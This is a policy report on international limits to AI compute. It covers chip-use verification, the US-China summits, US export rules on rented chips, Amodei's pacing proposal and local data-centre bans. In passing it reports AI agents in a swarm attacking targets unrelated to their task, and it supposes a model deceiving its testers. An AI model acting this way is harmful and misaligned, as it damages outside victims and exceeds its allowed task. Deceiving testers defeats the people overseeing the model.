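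Nobody could hide all of that in one place, so the error would more realistically come from hundreds of small sites missing from the records, or from large sites with slightly more chips than their owners declared. Scattered chips are much harder to combine for training, but a single missing 10-megawatt site could complete a frontier-sized run in about four months. That site would make up only 0.02% of the 50 gigawatts, and no realistic estimate of total capacity could be that precise. A safety agreement would therefore have to account for individual chips, whereas a market agreement could work with national totals like those for steel.

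### Checking what the chips are doing

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they must still find out whether the chips are being used for banned training. They can get some clues from power use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while a small group of chips can answer users' questions on its own. Governments could therefore limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, which would obstruct large training runs but leave most services working. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving users, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers.

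A more exact method is to repeat some of the work. A data centre's operator would declare everything its chips had done, such as answering particular questions with a particular model. Inspectors would pick pieces of this work at random, rerun them on a computer they trusted and compare the results. They would also check that the declared work accounted for all the time the chips were running. An operator who had secretly trained a model would have to invent other work to fill that time, and the invented results would not match the inspectors' own.

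Engineers are still developing this method. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot system it is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with devices that copy the network traffic. A successful pilot would not prove that the method works in a large data centre, which has thousands of racks, or against an operator who tries to deceive the inspectors.

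Controls built into the chips could eventually reduce the need for inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted 20 such mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. The ones that are feasible now mostly help with monitoring and administration. The ones an international treaty needs most are still in research and development:

- meters on the chip that record how much it has computed
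- proofs that a developer trained a model in the way it declared
- off switches in the hardware

The draft agreement cites an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Factories would then have to build them into new chips, or technicians would have to add them to old ones.

Opinions differ on how much this delay matters. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can already constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a non-expert who reviewed the technical work, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that the new tools would allow them to reopen. The 2025 draft would likewise require chips to stay off whenever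 inspectors couldn't verify their use.

A complete shutdown is easy to check but would be very expensive. Owners would lose rental income, and customers would lose services unrelated to dangerous training. Better verification would make an agreement harder to break, and also cheaper because those services could keep running, so governments might be more willing to sign it.

### Openness and secrets

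Inspections can also expose secrets and leave the inspected state less secure. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is a main obstacle to arms control. For some weapons, any monitoring thorough enough to show that a state is complying would also reveal enough to threaten its security.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side, and each will sign only if it expects to catch at least 80% of serious violations. Watching from outside exposes secrets worth only 1, but it catches 50% of violations, which is too few. Inspectors with full access catch 95% but expose secrets worth 12, which is more than the agreement is worth. Neither method makes an agreement possible, even though both sides want one. A method that caught 85% of violations and exposed secrets worth 4 would make one possible.

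Data centres hold both commercial and military secrets. A developer's code and training data could help a rival catch up, and a government may use the same data centres for intelligence work. A register of chips would also show an enemy which buildings to attack. The 2025 draft counts this as an advantage because the fear of losing its data centres might deter a country from cheating, but a defence ministry would probably disagree.

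How much a country has to reveal depends on the limit. Outsiders can estimate the total power of large data centres without entering them, so a capacity limit would expose little. A limit on training runs would require inspectors to learn what happens inside. Under the 2025 draft, developers would have to show American and Chinese inspectors the code and data for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> calculations. The inspectors would work under supervision, and the site would log what they looked at. They couldn't take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember useful ideas they had seen.

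Technical methods could reduce this exposure by using a machine to check the secret data. When a chip does a piece of work, a device on the network could record a hash of the data, a short code calculated from it. Nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the hash, but any later change to the data would produce a different hash. If inspectors chose to check that work, the operator would feed the original data into a sealed on-site computer. The computer would confirm that the hash matched, repeat the work, report only whether the result agreed, and erase its memory. Amodo is working on both the hashing and the erasure.

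Both governments would have to trust the sealed computer. The inspecting side would worry that the operator had rigged it to approve everything, and the operator would worry that it secretly sent data abroad. The two governments could design it together, or let each side take apart randomly chosen machines before the rest went into use. Off switches raise a similar problem, because a government would have to believe that a rival couldn't use them to disable its chips in a crisis.

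Some US and Chinese researchers already work together on these questions. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and how both countries could come to trust the research behind them. They conclude that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for methods that are both visible and confidential.

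Solving the secrecy problem would remove an obstacle to an agreement, but it wouldn't give governments a reason to want one. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya calls for much more work on verification but accepts that governments currently favour faster AI development and that the ability to check an agreement probably won't change this by itself. nacicankaya argues for starting now because leaders who later became alarmed might have too little time to develop the tools.

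## What are governments doing about compute now?

As of early December 2026, no government has agreed with another to build less compute. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions, while the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips. Some American analysts want democracies to build faster together. Most of the authorities blocking data centres are American towns and counties, and they have delayed little so far.

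### Two summits

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. The White House said the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't say what counts as an incident.

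The definition will determine how useful the channel is. If a Chinese company's AI agent attacked an American hospital, both governments would soon know and would want to talk. If a model deceived its testers in a laboratory and harmed nobody, the developer's government might prefer to keep quiet, even though the other government could learn more from that case.

Xi urged safeguards at the summit while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

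The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the small financial news site BigGo Finance, reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but doesn't list them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

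The military promise would be hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether an officer approved a strike or how carefully the officer considered it. It also doesn't require either country to give up any chips. None of the commitments reported from the two summits limits compute or requires the governments to exchange figures on it. Members of the Global Forum on steel had at least shared their capacity figures with one another within a year.

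The next chance for states to coordinate on compute is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The G20 called for the steel forum in 2016, but it is unlikely to call for a similar one on compute this year. The United States is the host and has asked the group not to govern AI. By July it had already stripped much of the substance from the agenda, according to Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026). The two presidents will probably spend their time on tariff cuts and the trade truce, which they left unsettled in Shenzhen.

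### The new rule on rented chips

American export controls used to have a large gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met.

Sellers now need a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

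At the speeds assumed in the 2025 treaty draft, 760 H100s would need about two weeks for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and four years for one of 10<sup>26</sup>, the size of a recent frontier run. The rule therefore lets Chinese start-ups run modest projects on rented American chips but makes it hard to train a frontier model on them. A large developer could try to rent 700 chips from each of ten owners, but the rule would count the chips together if the sites were networked to work as one. Without that networking, the sites would be poorly suited to training one large model.

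Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An owner that ignores the rule could keep its current chips but might not be able to replace them when they become obsolete. Exporters of nuclear fuel have similar leverage over their customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government suspects that companies there pass chips on to China. Buyers with an American parent company can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter must report those sales. The government will therefore learn more about where the chips are without a data-sharing agreement.

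At the same time, the Commerce Department formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The rule would have capped the quantity of advanced chips that many countries could import. It was the closest any government had come to limiting compute in much of the world, although it placed no limit on the United States.

The new controls probably don't reduce the total amount of compute. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other buyers the chips it can't sell to data centres with Chinese customers. In the long run the controls may increase the total, because they encourage China to build a second supply chain. Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but had ordered few "as they try to build out their own chip stack". He thinks China is many years behind.

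The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the United States to promoting American technology around the world, as long as buyers don't use it in ways that threaten national security. The rule's purpose isn't to limit total compute capacity.

### Pacing AI and denying chips to China

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow AI research if it becomes necessary, rather than an immediate pause.

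In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been helping to build its successors, so progress has sped up sharply since about the summer. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

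His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside experts work inside each leading AI company, with access like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic has committed itself to this step.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from their governments, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
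- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A few years ago he saw little point in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

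In the same essay, Amodei asks Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on remote access. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

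Amodei's two aims fit together better than Xiang suggests, at least from an American point of view. In the race model, a leader can be more careful when it is further ahead, so denying chips to China could give American companies more time for safety. But denying chips would make the third step harder if, as Goldstein and Salib argue, China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently behind.

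Stan remarks that the ministry treated an essay by one executive, Amodei, as if it were White House policy. The US Commerce Department did restrict remote access two months later, but not necessarily on Amodei's advice. The White House had its own reasons and is less interested than Amodei in slowing down at home.

Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Bessent defends this position on security grounds. He argues that attackers are already using dangerous Chinese models, and that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against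 them.

Beijing and Washington each support part of what an agreement would need. Xi calls for safeguards but wants access to chips, and Trump accepts some safeguards but wants to stay ahead. Neither has proposed a ceiling on compute, nor has Amodei, who says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### A coalition of democracies

The Carnegie Endowment's June 2026 study makes the fullest case for democracies to build more compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that whoever hosts the data centres will shape how people use AI and who controls it. They fear that authoritarian governments would use a lead for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They also think this lead would make catastrophic accidents more likely, because these governments tend to suppress dissent and hide failures.

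The study argues that even the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone. A coalition could combine its members' land, power stations, capital and chip industries. At present the members have very unequal computing power. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana.

Governments could increase their share without spending much public money by helping data centres open sooner, which is worth more to the owners than the usual tax breaks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked countries by how much a data centre there would be worth. The United States and the United Arab Emirates came first because large projects open soonest there, and Germany came last because they take longest there.

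Speeding up permits and grid connections would still add capacity, probably more cheaply than subsidies. Because private investors would pay for the data centres, finance ministers would have less reason to call for restraint than they did when governments were paying for sugar bounties and battleships.

The coalition aims to stay ahead of its rivals, which it could do at many different levels of compute. If it had 80 gigawatts and China had 15, doubling both would double the total but leave the ratio unchanged. Britain, Japan and the United States had the same problem with their navies in 1922, and they agreed to fix a ratio at a lower level. A coalition that only builds faster, without an agreement with China, gives China a reason to build faster too.

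The United States also leads supply-chain pacts with its allies. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and others on securing the materials, factories and energy that AI needs. It aims to make supply more reliable, which makes expansion easier. Less than a year later, Washington began to require chip licences for five countries, including Singapore.

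The coalition could eventually make restraint easier, because its members would control most of the supply of advanced chips, but they would have to change their goal first.

### The local revolt

American communities object to data centres because they use a lot of electricity and water, make noise and take up land. Local governments passed 173 moratoriums, or temporary bans, in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, and more than 300 in all by the end of October, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) gives a higher figure, perhaps because it also includes permanent bans.

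Voters supported restrictions on data centres in all but one of the 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. More than half of the measures were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

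These votes are good evidence of anger in the places that held them. But many of those places may have voted because someone had proposed a data centre nearby, so the results don't show that 40 out of 41 American towns would reject one. Other towns have continued to restrict data centres since the election. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted five to none to extend its ban until the end of June 2027, according to Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

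States have been more cautious. New York's governor paused environmental permits for larger data centres in July, but most governors and state lawmakers were wary of following (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Maine's legislature was the first to approve a statewide moratorium, which covered data centres larger than 20 megawatts, but the governor vetoed it (Blackridge Research, *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection*). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit that is adding months to the wait for a grid connection, and the state's environmental regulator has also paused permits.

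In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would ban building or upgrading data centres of 20 megawatts or more until Congress adopts comprehensive safeguards. Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, has also called for a national moratorium. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues against relying on such bans, but notes that they have supporters in both parties and that the public's concerns are genuine.

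The Sanders bill comes closer to a safety limit than any local ban, because it would stop construction until there are rules for AI. Its effect would depend on how "upgrading" is defined. If owners could still replace old chips, computing power would keep growing inside existing buildings; otherwise, most American AI chips would be out of date within about four years. A new site just under the bill's limit could hold nearly 20,000 H100s, enough to complete a frontier-sized training run in about two months. Trump would have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.

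### How much the bans have delayed

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, about the same as Morgan Stanley's forecast. Davis and Olson compare this figure with the American moratoriums, although it covers the whole world. In SemiAnalysis's report on the elections, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect 33.8 gigawatts in the 20 American states that will add the most. About three-quarters of that was under construction by 1 November.

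SemiAnalysis also checked individual projects in the areas with moratoriums and expected only three to open late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three total 2.3 gigawatts, which is 11% of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in those areas and about 6% of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027. Most of the bans came too late to stop a project, covered a different site, or applied to a permit that the developer didn't need.

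This estimate leaves out the pause in Texas and predates the November votes. SemiAnalysis sells its data to the industry and its investors, and it has sharply dismissed people who doubt the buildout. But its forecast for 2027 rests partly on physical evidence. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 sites with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. Most are more than half finished and already have cooling and electrical equipment installed outside.

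The bans could have a much larger effect in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, and developers haven't started building most of it. Barkin and colleagues consider a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk. MacCarthy and Klaus cite one estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states backing a pause, and another that about half of proposed additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. If half of the 2028 additions were exposed to bans, and the bans again delayed 11% of that half, they would delay about 3.4 gigawatts. The figure could be several times higher, because a ban can more easily stop a project before construction starts.

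Fewer data centres also don't necessarily mean less compute. SemiAnalysis thinks the shortage could shift from data centres to chips. If it does, a developer that loses a site in Ohio can install the same chips in another data centre, and the ban won't reduce the world's compute until data centres become scarce again.

### Where the data centres go instead

A town can gain from banning a data centre without any agreement with its neighbours. It avoids the noise and the strain on its power grid, and its residents can still use AI models that run elsewhere. This incentive is the reverse of the one in the subsidy game, where each government gains by attracting the industry. It explains how local restraint could spread so quickly without negotiations. But much of that restraint may only move data centres around, because a developer can apply in the next county and some rural counties will want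 the tax revenue.

There is little direct evidence so far that the American bans have made data centres move. Nobody appears to have published a count of relocated projects, and the small delays suggest that few developers have had to move. The ranking in the Carnegie model suggests where they might go if the delays became national. A one-year delay would drop the United States from first to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. India could rise to second by speeding up its own projects by a year. A national halt would therefore push at least some construction abroad, unless those countries joined the halt or chip exporters refused to supply them.

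Many places outside the United States have also restricted data centres, according to Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*. From 2021, Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new ones around Dublin because existing data centres were using so much of the city's electricity. As in America, the aim was to protect the grid. The Irish restriction was not a response to a surplus of compute or the dangers of AI.

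Singapore is the clearest example of leakage. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save land and power, and began to allow a small number again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which had few data centres at the time and is now one of the largest markets in South-East Asia. They had other reasons to build there too, including cheap land and Chinese customers looking for chips. The American government is now trying to cut off those customers' access, so a data centre in Johor needs an American licence for any further advanced chips unless it qualifies for the exemption for American-owned buyers.
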